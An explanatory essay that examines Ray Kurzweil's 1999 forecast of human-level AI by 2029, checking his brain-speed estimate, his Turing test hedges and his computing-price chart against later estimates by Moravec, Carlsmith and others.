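# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI from the growth of computing power, and how it has been judged

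## What Kurzweil predicted in 1999

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer known for a reading machine for the blind, music synthesizers, speech-recognition software and many forecasts of what computers would do by particular dates. According to *The Story of the 21st Century* (Zacks, 2000), an interview in the magazine Technology Review, he trained in computer science and creative writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold his first major company to Xerox in 1980 and had founded half a dozen more since. He later worked at Google, and MIT News reported in October 2025 that he had become chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded.

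In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil argued that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, that a cheap machine would match the computing speed of a human brain by around 2020, and that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He estimated the brain's speed at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, referred to below as the "brain figure". Most people now repeat the forecast as "AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2029", but Kurzweil's 1999 wording was longer and more hedged, and it contained separate claims, some of which could come true while others fail.

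### The terms he used

Kurzweil judges machine intelligence by the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human "foil", each of which tries to convince the judge that it is human. If the judge cannot tell which is which, the computer passes, and Kurzweil credits it with human-level intelligence. His glossary notes that Turing left important details open, including the length of the interview and the sophistication of the judge. A program that fools a casual user for five minutes might not fool a specialist for an hour, so a forecast that computers will "pass the Turing test" means little until someone specifies those details. In a 1995 talk, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), Kurzweil added that failing the test does not show a lack of human-level intelligence, since dolphins may be highly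 intelligent but have no fingers to type with.

Kurzweil measures computing speed in calculations per second (cps), but he uses "calculation" in more than one sense. For the historical machines in his price table, it means an addition. A 1998 Pentium II personal computer took five billionths of a second to add two numbers, so he rated it at 200 million cps. For the brain, it means a "neural connection calculation", the basic step in a neural network, which is a program loosely modelled on brain cells. This step multiplies the strength of one connection by the incoming signal and adds the product to a running total. Engineers today more often measure speed in FLOPS, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a machine does per second. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A connection calculation on such numbers takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an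 addition, so a speed in connection calculations per second doubles when converted to FLOPS. That difference hardly matters given how uncertain the brain's speed is.

Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil's versions are looser and vary. In the 1995 talk, he said that speed and density both double every 18 months, and he traced the pattern back to the card-reading machines of the 1890 census, decades before chips existed. In the 1999 glossary, he said that transistors halve in size every 24 months. This doubles both the number of components and the speed of each, so computing power quadruples every two years, or doubles every year.

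Kurzweil expected Moore's law to run out by 2020, with transistor features only a few atoms thick. The 2029 forecast therefore depends on a broader claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that technologies such as computing improve exponentially, and that when one reaches its limits, another replaces it. His 1999 definition is nearly mystical ("As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up"). In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he explains more plainly that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

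### The claims for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Kurzweil wrote the last part of the 1999 book as reports from the future, in the present tense, with one chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Prices are in 1999 dollars.

| Year | Computing speed | Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A $1,000 personal computer does about a trillion cps. Supercomputers reach the brain figure. | Computers still fail. Confidence grows that they will pass "within another one or two decades". |
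| 2019 | A cheap device reaches the brain figure. | Many reports of passes, none of which meets the criteria of knowledgeable observers. |
| 2029 | $1,000 buys the speed of about 1,000 brains, or 2 × 10^19 cps. | Computers appear to pass forms of the test "deemed valid by both human and nonhuman authorities". Controversy persists. |

The 2009 entry gives a range of 2019 to 2029, and the later chapters place the event at the end of that range. They also suggest how hard a test Kurzweil had in mind. The chapters close with conversations between Kurzweil and an invented reader, Molly, who in 2019 has just served as a Turing test judge. She needs about twenty minutes to spot the computer, and grows suspicious only when it talks without much sympathy about being angry with its daughter. A few of her fellow judges never work it out, but "they weren't very sophisticated". So the 2019 passes that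 Kurzweil expected people to dismiss involve short tests and weak judges, and the 2029 claim presumably concerns a longer and more demanding test. He didn't specify a time limit or a panel of judges, though.

Kurzweil wrote of 2029, "It is difficult to cite human capabilities of which machines are incapable." In the same chapter, he predicted that machines would create significant new knowledge with little or no human help, that many of the leading artists would be machines, and that almost no humans would work in production, agriculture or transportation. He also predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would largely accept the claim.

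Kurzweil expresses a different doubt each time he states the Turing test prediction. In one passage of the 2029 chapter, people dispute whether computers have passed valid forms of the test. A page later, computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms", and the dispute is over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence "in all of its diversity". In the glossary, computers "are passing the test" by 2029, and the remaining debate is over whether the test is any good. These hedges make the prediction hard to refute. If computers in 2029 pass most of the tests that people set them, while experts still argue about what this proves, that would fit the 1999 text quite well. The sentence about human capabilities is easier to refute. If anyone in 2029 can readily name ordinary mental abilities that machines lack, Kurzweil was wrong on that point, whatever happens in the Turing test.

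Kurzweil was also less consistent about dates than the chapter headings suggest. In the prologue, he predicted that during the 2010s it "will become increasingly difficult to draw any clear distinction" between what human and machine intelligence can do, and that computers would learn to read and understand documents on their own in the same decade. About a page later, he predicted that machines would come to rival "any particular human skill" only "over the next several decades". The prologue alone does not suggest 2029, which is the date of a chapter that Kurzweil set at a round interval from the others.

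### Hardware and intelligence as separate claims

Kurzweil distinguished matching the brain's computing power from matching its intelligence, though many summaries treat the two as one claim. He wrote in the prologue that reaching the brain's capacity "will not automatically" give computers the flexibility of human thought, and that the organization and content of that capacity, which he called the software of intelligence, matter just as much. In the interview with Zacks, he called computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he presented the hardware claim, that $1,000 would buy the brain's estimated computing capacity in about twenty years, as one that many observers already accepted. "What's more controversial", he said, is whether the software will exist.

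Kurzweil's 1999 timetable puts two to three decades between the first hardware as fast as the brain and the first valid pass of the Turing test, so the objection that fast hardware does not think by itself does not contradict his forecast. He predicted that supercomputers would reach his figure for the brain's speed in 2009 and that computers would continue to fail the test. His glossary even states that the idle computers on the Internet of 1998 together had enough capacity to match a brain, "at least in terms of hardware capability". By the time a computer passes the test, he expected the price of brain-speed computing to have fallen to a thousandth of its 2019 level of $1,000.

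But the separation also creates a problem for Kurzweil. If hardware is not sufficient, even an accurate curve of computing prices cannot establish the date of 2029 without a further assumption about how long the software will take. In 1999 he offered several routes to the software, chiefly copying the brain's circuitry from scans and training large neural networks, and he called them "credible scenarios". Such scenarios show that the software could be developed, but not when. The hardware claim could therefore prove exactly right without adding support for the intelligence claim.

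The hardware claim also contains a smaller inconsistency about price. The device that matches the brain figure costs $4,000 in the 2019 chapter but $1,000 in the table of contents and the time line at the back. Kurzweil doesn't explain the difference in the book, and either figure may be a mistake. Since he believed that computers were doubling in speed every twelve months, a fourfold difference in price amounts to two years of progress. Anyone checking the prediction against real prices should say which figure they are using.

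### From the Turing test to "AGI by 2029"

Kurzweil had made a version of this forecast before 1999, and he revised it afterwards. In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. By 1999 he had narrowed this to the early end of the range, a much bolder prediction and the one that people remember. According to Kurzweil, speaking in 1995, Turing had expected a computer to pass by early in the twenty-first century.

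*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the 2029 date famous. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* interview, Kurzweil described his 1999 prediction as computers passing the Turing test in 2029 and agreed that he had repeated it in 2005. The 2005 book added a second date, 2045, for the "singularity", his name for the point at which humans merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which covers the books of 1990, 1999 and 2005 together, describes him as confident that researchers will have reverse engineered the human brain by 2029. That goes further than the 1999 book, in which fewer than half of the brain's specialized regions are understood by that year.

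By 2024, Kurzweil and his publisher were describing the 1999 prediction in different terms. The publisher's note on the cover of *The Singularity is Nearer* credits his books of 1999 and 2005 with predicting that computers would reach "human-level intelligence by 2029". In a TED talk that April, *The Last 6 Decades of AI* (2024), Kurzweil recalled being asked in 1999 when the world would see AGI and answering 2029. Two months later, in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that in 1999 he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do".

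Kurzweil gave his fullest statement from this period in an email to the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus on 22 June 2024. Marcus had read Kurzweil's interview with the journalist Steven Levy and concluded that Kurzweil was pushing AGI back, perhaps to 2032. "I have not revised and not redefined my prediction of AGI", Kurzweil wrote. He still defined AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and still expected it by 2029. His remark to Levy had concerned the very best human poets, a higher bar than "mere" AGI and one that might take longer to reach. Marcus (2024) printed the email with a correction.

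Kurzweil's claim in the email that he has not redefined it is consistent with his statements of that spring and summer, but the standard has changed since the book, from a conversation with a judge to the whole range of educated mental work. Kurzweil would probably see no difference, because he holds that a machine that passes a proper Turing test has human-level intelligence by definition, and because the sentence about human capabilities in the 2029 chapter comes close to the later idea of AGI. Readers who do not share his view of the test will see a considerable difference. A system might converse well for hours and still be unable to do a month of an engineer's or an accountant's work. Another might do the work but fail the test because it knows too much or answers too fast to pass for a person.

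Kurzweil hasn't kept to the newer definition either. In an interview written up by TWiT, a podcast network, he described AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do" all at once, which no educated human can do. A machine could meet the definition in the email to Marcus and fall well short of this one. The 1999 wording is the fairest basis for judging a forecast made in 1999, and the email is the best guide to what Kurzweil has since committed himself to. "AGI by 2029" is a reasonable shorthand for the commitment in the email, but as a summary of the 1999 forecast it leaves out the Turing test and all the hedges.

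### Two wrong numbers

In March 1999, within weeks of publication, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, part review and part interview, misreported Kurzweil's figure for the brain's speed as "about 20 billion calculations per second". It omitted the word "million", making the number a million times too small. The mistaken figure is also inconsistent with his timetable, because the $1,000 computer he predicted for 2009, at a trillion cps, would then have been as fast as fifty brains.

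A second error is still circulating. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article that the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije reprinted in November 2026, writes that Kurzweil in 1999 expected AGI in 2029, once technology could manage a trillion operations per second. In the book, a trillion calculations per second is the speed of an ordinary $1,000 computer in 2009. The book's figure for the brain is 20,000 times that speed, and its figure for a $1,000 computer in 2029 is 20 million times that speed.

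Kurzweil himself gave the figure that Orf uses. "I figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second to do AGI", he told the TED audience, "So I estimated 2029", and he repeated the figure to Science Friday in June. Orf, who quotes from the TED talk, seems to have accepted it on his word.

Kurzweil's meaning is less clear. Both times he was discussing his chart of calculations per second *per dollar*, and he may have taken the trillion from that scale. If so, $20,000 of hardware would match the brain figure. That is a sensible claim, but not the one he made in 1999, when he expected a single dollar to buy that much computing by 2029. The retelling also leaves out the software. In the 2024 version, AGI arrives once the line on the chart reaches a certain height, an inference Kurzweil had warned against in his prologue.

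## How he estimated the brain's computing speed

The brain figure is the product of three round numbers. Kurzweil took the human brain to have about 100 billion neurons (nerve cells), each with an average of 1,000 connections to its neighbours, and each connection to perform 200 calculations per second:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

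Multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron gives 100 trillion (10^14) connections. Kurzweil treated each connection as a very slow processor working at the same time as the others, so he multiplied the number of connections by the speed of one to get the brain's speed. He called the result "conservatively high" and added that other estimates were lower by one to three orders of magnitude, which would put them between 2 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^15. A high estimate makes the forecast more cautious, because the more computing the brain does, the longer it takes for a cheap machine to match it.

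In that passage he cites no source for any of the three numbers. They have aged differently.

### Neurons and connections

The figure of 100 billion neurons was common in 1999. According to Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, published estimates had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling at 100 billion around 1991, with no clear study to support it. In 2009 a team that included the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the cells in four men's brains and reported an average of 86 billion neurons, which became the standard figure. Goriely, a mathematician, calculates that four brains can only place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got a lower range, 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. Even 61 billion would lower Kurzweil's estimate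 of the brain's speed by only about 40 percent, whereas other factors in the calculation may be wrong a hundredfold.

The number of connections is less certain. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues built a computer model of a whole human brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. That is just under 1,200 synapses per neuron, close to Kurzweil's average. But *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses for the cerebral cortex alone, the folded outer layer of the brain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts only about 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent of the total, in the cortex, so cortical neurons would average at least 6,000 synapses each and perhaps ten times as many. Kurzweil's total of 100 trillion is therefore at the bottom of the current range.

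Kurzweil's total may also count each connection twice. Every synapse joins two neurons, so counting connections at both ends doubles the number of synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron for this reason. Kurzweil wrote only of connections "between each neuron and its neighbors", so it is unclear whether his total should be halved too.

### Signals and operations

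The 200 calculations per second are the weakest part of the estimate. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explained such a figure by saying that a synapse needs about five milliseconds to reset after a signal, so it can handle at most 200 signals per second. Real neurons usually fire far less often. In Feng and colleagues' model, most neurons do not fire at most steps of the simulation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per second. At one signal per second, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections would carry 10^14 signals per second, 200 times fewer than he counted.

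Kurzweil has a reasonable defence, which depends on the kind of machine imitating the brain. A conventional artificial neural network recalculates every connection at every step, even where the incoming signal is zero. If it had to keep time to within five milliseconds, it would need 200 steps per second whether or not anything was happening, and the ceiling would be the right number. Kurzweil was pricing roughly this sort of hardware. A program that does work only when a signal arrives, like the one Feng and colleagues wrote, needs much less arithmetic.

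Another doubt is whether Kurzweil was right to count each arriving signal as one connection calculation, a multiplication and an addition. In a living neuron, a signal's effect can also depend on the exact timing of the signals and the surrounding chemistry, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. It can depend on where the signal lands, too, because inputs interact on the dendrites, the branching fibres that collect them. *Of mice and men* compares mouse and human neurons from the temporal cortex and finds significantly more dendritic branches in the human cells. This makes it harder to assume that each signal involves only one multiplication and one addition, although more branches do not prove that a neuron does more computing.

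Estimates of the extra work vary widely. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal at a synapse. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that capturing these interactions in detail would take about a thousand calculations per signal.

These errors partly cancel. Kurzweil used a firing rate at least 200 times the likely average, which makes his figure too high. But his connection count may be ten times too low, and his assumption of one calculation per signal may be too low by a factor of 100 or more. The product could still be close to the right answer, but only because errors in opposite directions happened to be about the same size.

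### "Is the brain big enough?"

Kurzweil worried that neurons might be "far more capable than we think they are", in which case machines would take longer to match them. In a boxed passage of the 1999 book, he tested his numbers against what people know.

Kurzweil reported that studies of chess grandmasters, doctors and writers consistently suggest that an expert has mastered 50,000 to 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as board positions, medical concepts or words. He guessed that a person's general knowledge, including common sense, recognizing faces and catching balls, is a thousand times larger, or about 100 million chunks. Dividing the brain's 100 trillion connections by 100 million chunks gives a million connections per chunk. The artificial networks of the 1990s could model a face, a letter shape or a speech sound with as few as a thousand connections. Kurzweil concluded that the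 brain had more than enough connections for this knowledge even if its neurons were as simple as the artificial ones, so he did not need to assume anything more complicated.

The argument does answer the narrow objection that simple neurons could not hold all that knowledge. If the division had left only ten connections per chunk, the objection would have been right, and real neurons would have to be doing something more complex. But the argument tests the brain's storage, not its speed. It doesn't use the figure of 200 calculations per second, so the result would be the same if each connection worked twice a second or 20,000 times a second.

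Passing shows only that simple neurons would be enough for this purpose, not that real neurons are simple. Kurzweil attributed the surplus to the brain's inefficiency, since it keeps many redundant connections to survive the loss of neurons. That is plausible, but it implies that a well-designed machine could work with far fewer connections, and that his estimate for the brain therefore overstates what a machine needs.

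The inputs are also uncertain. In 1999 Kurzweil assumed that professional knowledge was 0.1 percent of what a person knows. In 2005 he raised that share to 1 percent, which cut his estimate of the total to 10 million chunks. At a million bits per chunk, he put human memory at 10^13 bits. When he instead counted the details of every connection between neurons, he got 10^18 bits, or 100,000 times as many. The two figures differ because the first is based on what a brain achieves and the second on everything that goes on inside it. Estimates of computing speed diverge for the same reason.

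### Estimates from what the brain does

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already understood, rather than counting synapses. He estimated how much computing a program needed to do that job, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's speed from that of the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before they reach the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, and the retina processes roughly ten images per second. A robot vision program of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take a million × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain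 is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the brain, a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure.

The weak step is the scaling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimate had grown. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His measurement of the retina did not change between the last two estimates, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the change in scaling rule. No one knows whether a cubic centimetre of tissue that handles language needs the same amount of computing as one that detects edges.

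Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing speed in a paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible.

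Kurzweil adopted this approach in 2005. To Moravec's retina he added two more cases:

- Lloyd Watts, who built software modelled on human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations per second. The brain regions responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10^14 for the whole.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, needed 10^8 calculations per second. Extended to 100 billion neurons, that becomes 10^15.

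Kurzweil took the rough agreement as support for the method and rounded up to 10^16 calculations per second to be safe. Because this was only half his 1999 figure, readers of the two books could easily miss how much his approach had changed. He had based the 1999 figure on a count of the brain's connections, all running at maximum speed, while the 2005 figure came from working models of particular regions, plus a safety margin of at least a factor of ten. He still used the older count to estimate what copying a specific person's mind might require. At a thousand calculations per signal, it gave 10^19 calculations per second, which he thought might be necessary.

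The agreement among the three cases is weaker evidence than Kurzweil suggests. All three involve the senses or the control of movement, which engineers could already partly imitate, and extending them to the whole brain assumes that the rest of it needs about as much computation per neuron or per gram. The cerebellum is a poor guide to the cortex in this respect. It holds more than half of the brain's neurons, as Kurzweil notes in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, and it repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

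### Estimates from physics and from detailed simulation

In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimates the brain's computing speed from its energy use. He puts the energy needed to send a nerve impulse one millimetre at about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a brain that runs on 10 watts can move its impulses a combined 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. Dividing this by the average distance between synapses gives the maximum number of signals per second, and Merkle concludes that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 fits this energy limit only if impulses reach a new synapse every tenth of a millimetre and the brain uses no energy for anything else.

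Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain's inner workings can be much larger than Kurzweil's. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University made estimates for successive levels of detail. Grace (2015) reports that they put a network of simple spiking neurons at 10^18 FLOPS, fifty times Kurzweil's figure, and a model that included the electrical behaviour inside each cell at 10^22. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the full range of their estimates as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS. Researchers still do not know which level is detailed enough.

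Researchers do not know how much detail a simulation needs to reproduce even a worm's behaviour. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and an ordinary computer can easily run a simulation of it. Yet OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has reproduced basic movement but not the animal's full range of behaviour. The same report lists the necessary level of detail as something that research on the species might reveal.

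Sandberg and Bostrom's higher figures count against Kurzweil's estimate only if intelligence requires the brain's chemical detail, and a machine might match a brain's abilities without copying its chemistry. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers thinks much of that detail is necessary. Dettmers (2015) argued that a single neuron's dendrites and internal signals function like a small multi-layered network, and estimated the brain's speed at about 10^21 FLOPS, some 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure. He therefore rejected Kurzweil's timetable altogether.

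### Carlsmith's review and newer figures

Carlsmith made the fullest comparison of these approaches, consulting more than 30 experts (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). He considered four methods: modeling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a region that machines can imitate (as Moravec did), using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and measuring how much information the brain's parts exchange. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and unlikely (less than 10 percent) that more than 10^21 FLOPS is needed.

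Carlsmith's estimate is probably the best single guide to the question, though "more likely than not" is a modest level of confidence and his two thresholds differ by a factor of a million. It supports Kurzweil's description of his own figure as conservatively high. Kurzweil's figure for the brain doubles to 4 × 10^16 when converted to FLOPS, which is 40 times the amount Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

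Work from 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range of estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, but describes the unit as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOPS, and 6.24 × 10^18 in a further calculation. Like Kurzweil's estimate, this paper's range is based on maximum firing rates, which helps to explain why it is so high.

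Feng and colleagues' simulation ran at 24.44 petaflops, or 2.4 × 10^16 FLOPS, which is close to Kurzweil's estimate. But this is the supercomputer's speed, and it is little evidence of the brain's speed unless one also knows how long the machine took to simulate one second of activity. A slower computer could run the same model at a tenth of the rate and take ten times as long.

The simulation is more informative about whether calculations per second is the right unit. The program used roughly 1 percent of its processors' theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPS. Most of the difficulty was in storing the synapses and moving signals between processors. The average message was only 357 bytes long, while the network's links need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. A machine that works like a brain may need fast memory and communication more than fast arithmetic, and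 calculations per second doesn't measure the speed of either memory or communication.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Compared with the brain figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from switching operations (early 1970s) | 10^12 | 1/20,000 |
| Moravec, from the retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 1/200 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 1/20 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, to match the brain's abilities | 10^16 | 1/2 |
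| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 50 times |
| Kurzweil, 2005, to copy a particular mind | 10^19 | 500 times |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 50,000 times |

Some of the operations in the table are computer instructions and others are FLOP, but converting them to a single unit would change the ratios by much less than the differences between the rows.

### What an error costs in time

Kurzweil's main answer to this uncertainty is that it makes little difference to the date. A tenfold increase in computing power per dollar takes about 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. In 1999 he assumed that each doubling took one year, so if his estimate of the brain's speed were ten times too low, the hardware would arrive about 3.3 years later than he forecast. If the estimate were a thousand times too low, the delay would be about ten years.

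In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein objected that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen and a billionfold error by twenty-six. With steady annual doubling, the delays would be longer, at ten, twenty and thirty years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he shortened his figures to about eight, fifteen and twenty-one years. He could do so only by assuming that the doubling time keeps shrinking, an assumption he had deliberately left out of his main calculation in 1999.

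The reply's arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a modest error in counting neurons would not ruin the forecast. It also makes the forecast depend more heavily on the price of computing. If price-performance doubles every two years, a thousandfold error delays the forecast date by twenty years, but if the doubling stops, waiting longer will not make up the difference. The same arithmetic works in reverse if Kurzweil's estimate was too high. If Moravec's 10^14 is right, affordable hardware should arrive between seven and eight doublings earlier than Kurzweil calculated.

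## How he got from the price of computing to the year 2020

To turn the brain figure into a date, Kurzweil had to estimate when an affordable machine would run that fast. He took the price of computing in the late 1990s, assumed that the speed a dollar could buy would double every year, and counted the doublings. He supported the assumption, which is harder to judge than the simple arithmetic, with a chart of past machines and a theory of why technology improves faster and faster.

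### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil gathered figures for 49 calculating machines, which he dated from 1900 to 1998. For each one he worked out the cps, here meaning additions per second, that $1,000 in 1998 dollars would have bought. A 1908 Hollerith tabulator took 50 seconds per addition and cost the equivalent of $154,000, so $1,000 bought about 0.00013 cps. A $1,500 Pentium II personal computer in 1998 provided 133 million cps per $1,000, about a trillion times as much.

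He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. He then fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve of the form

log(cps per $1,000) = a + bt + ct² + dt³ + et⁴

where t is the year. The last three terms allow the curve to bend if growth stalls or speeds up. Kurzweil's curve came out close to a straight line, with a slight upward bend. He concluded that computing had grown exponentially since the start of the twentieth century.

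The bend is larger than "slight" suggests. By Kurzweil's reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s, so the line is three times as steep at the end as at the beginning. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described the same 49 machines differently: "I didn't get a straight line. What I got was another exponential curve." An upward curve suggests that the doubling time will keep shrinking, but for the 1999 forecast he used the constant doubling time that a straight line would justify, which he called the more conservative choice.

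### Five technologies and a law

The chart shows only past growth, and Kurzweil relied on the law of accelerating returns to argue that it would continue. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the 1990s, computers worked out many details of the next generation's design, so each improvement made further improvements quicker. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil added a second feedback, in which people put more resources into computing as it gets cheaper, and the growth rate itself rises.

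Any single technology eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil therefore divided his 49 machines into five groups:

- 5 mechanical devices
- 3 machines built from electromechanical relays
- 11 built from vacuum tubes
- 12 built from separate transistors
- 18 built from integrated circuits, the chips that Moore's law describes

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that engineers shrank vacuum tubes every year until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and computing then moved to transistors. He said the trend showed no trace of the Great Depression or either world war. He expected a sixth technology, probably circuits built in three dimensions, to take over from flat chips by about 2020. The 1999 book also lists carbon nanotubes, light, DNA and quantum effects as candidates.

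This history helps Kurzweil answer Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM. Isaac suggested that Moore's law was only a set of industry expectations and goals, which chip makers met because they had all planned around them. That might explain the steady progress of chips, but the makers of relay and vacuum-tube computers had no such shared goals.

The 2020 date depends less on the law than Kurzweil's presentation implies. On his timetable, ordinary chips would keep improving almost long enough to match his estimate of the brain's speed, and in the museum interview he said "conventional silicon" would be enough. He needed a sixth technology mainly for his later predictions, including that $1,000 would buy the speed of a thousand brains in 2029.

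### Objections to the chart and the law

The earliest point on the chart is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the 1830s and never completed. Kurzweil placed it at 1900, his estimate of when its mechanical technology became feasible, and assigned it a price of $1 million in the money of the time.

The trend depends partly on which real machines Kurzweil included. His data for 1977 include both the Cray 1, a supercomputer, and the Apple II, a home computer. The Cray was a thousand times faster, but the Apple delivered seven times as much speed per dollar. The PDP-8 minicomputer of 1965 delivered 36 times as much speed per dollar as IBM's large 360 Model 75 of 1966. Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, also beat the IBM 704 of 1955 on this measure. Every machine from 1982 onwards is a personal computer, while most of the earlier ones were large machines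 for institutions, so part of the rise comes from a change in the kind of computer he counted.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether exponential trends like this were real or a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones. His objection is stronger against Kurzweil's broader history of life and technology, in which Kurzweil himself decides which events count as milestones, than against the computing chart, which relies on the speeds and prices of computers. The 36-fold gap between the two machines of the 1960s equals only about five doublings, and the chart covers about forty. Choosing different machines could not make the trend disappear, although it could easily change the doubling time over a decade or two.

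A more basic objection is that exponential growth always ends. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, argues that natural processes which seem to grow exponentially turn out to follow S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* also puts a number on the growth that remains. Once an S-curve starts to fall visibly below the matching exponential, it has only about a factor of ten left to go. The usual formula for such a curve shows why:

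x = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which x reaches half the ceiling. The curve is always below the pure exponential by the fraction x/M. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is 10 percent below the exponential, and someone might notice the difference at about that point.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 required growth of more than eight millionfold. He wrote that computing was approaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes dramatic, but an exponential curve has no knee. The place where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the axes. If growth had instead been starting to level off, the forecast would have been hopeless. The factor of ten applies only in that case, and the price of computing fell by much more than a factor of ten after 1999.

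Kurzweil had anticipated the objection that exponential trends end. He agreed that most do, and gave the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they meet a predator or run out of food. He argued that computing was different because it needs only two resources, both unlimited. One is the growing "order" of the technology, by which he meant information that serves a purpose. The other is the "chaos" around it, which supplies new options to try. He made the same point with learning curves. A slug learning to climb a tree improves quickly and then levels off, but humans can invent new skills, and in his view this innovation keeps their progress from levelling off.

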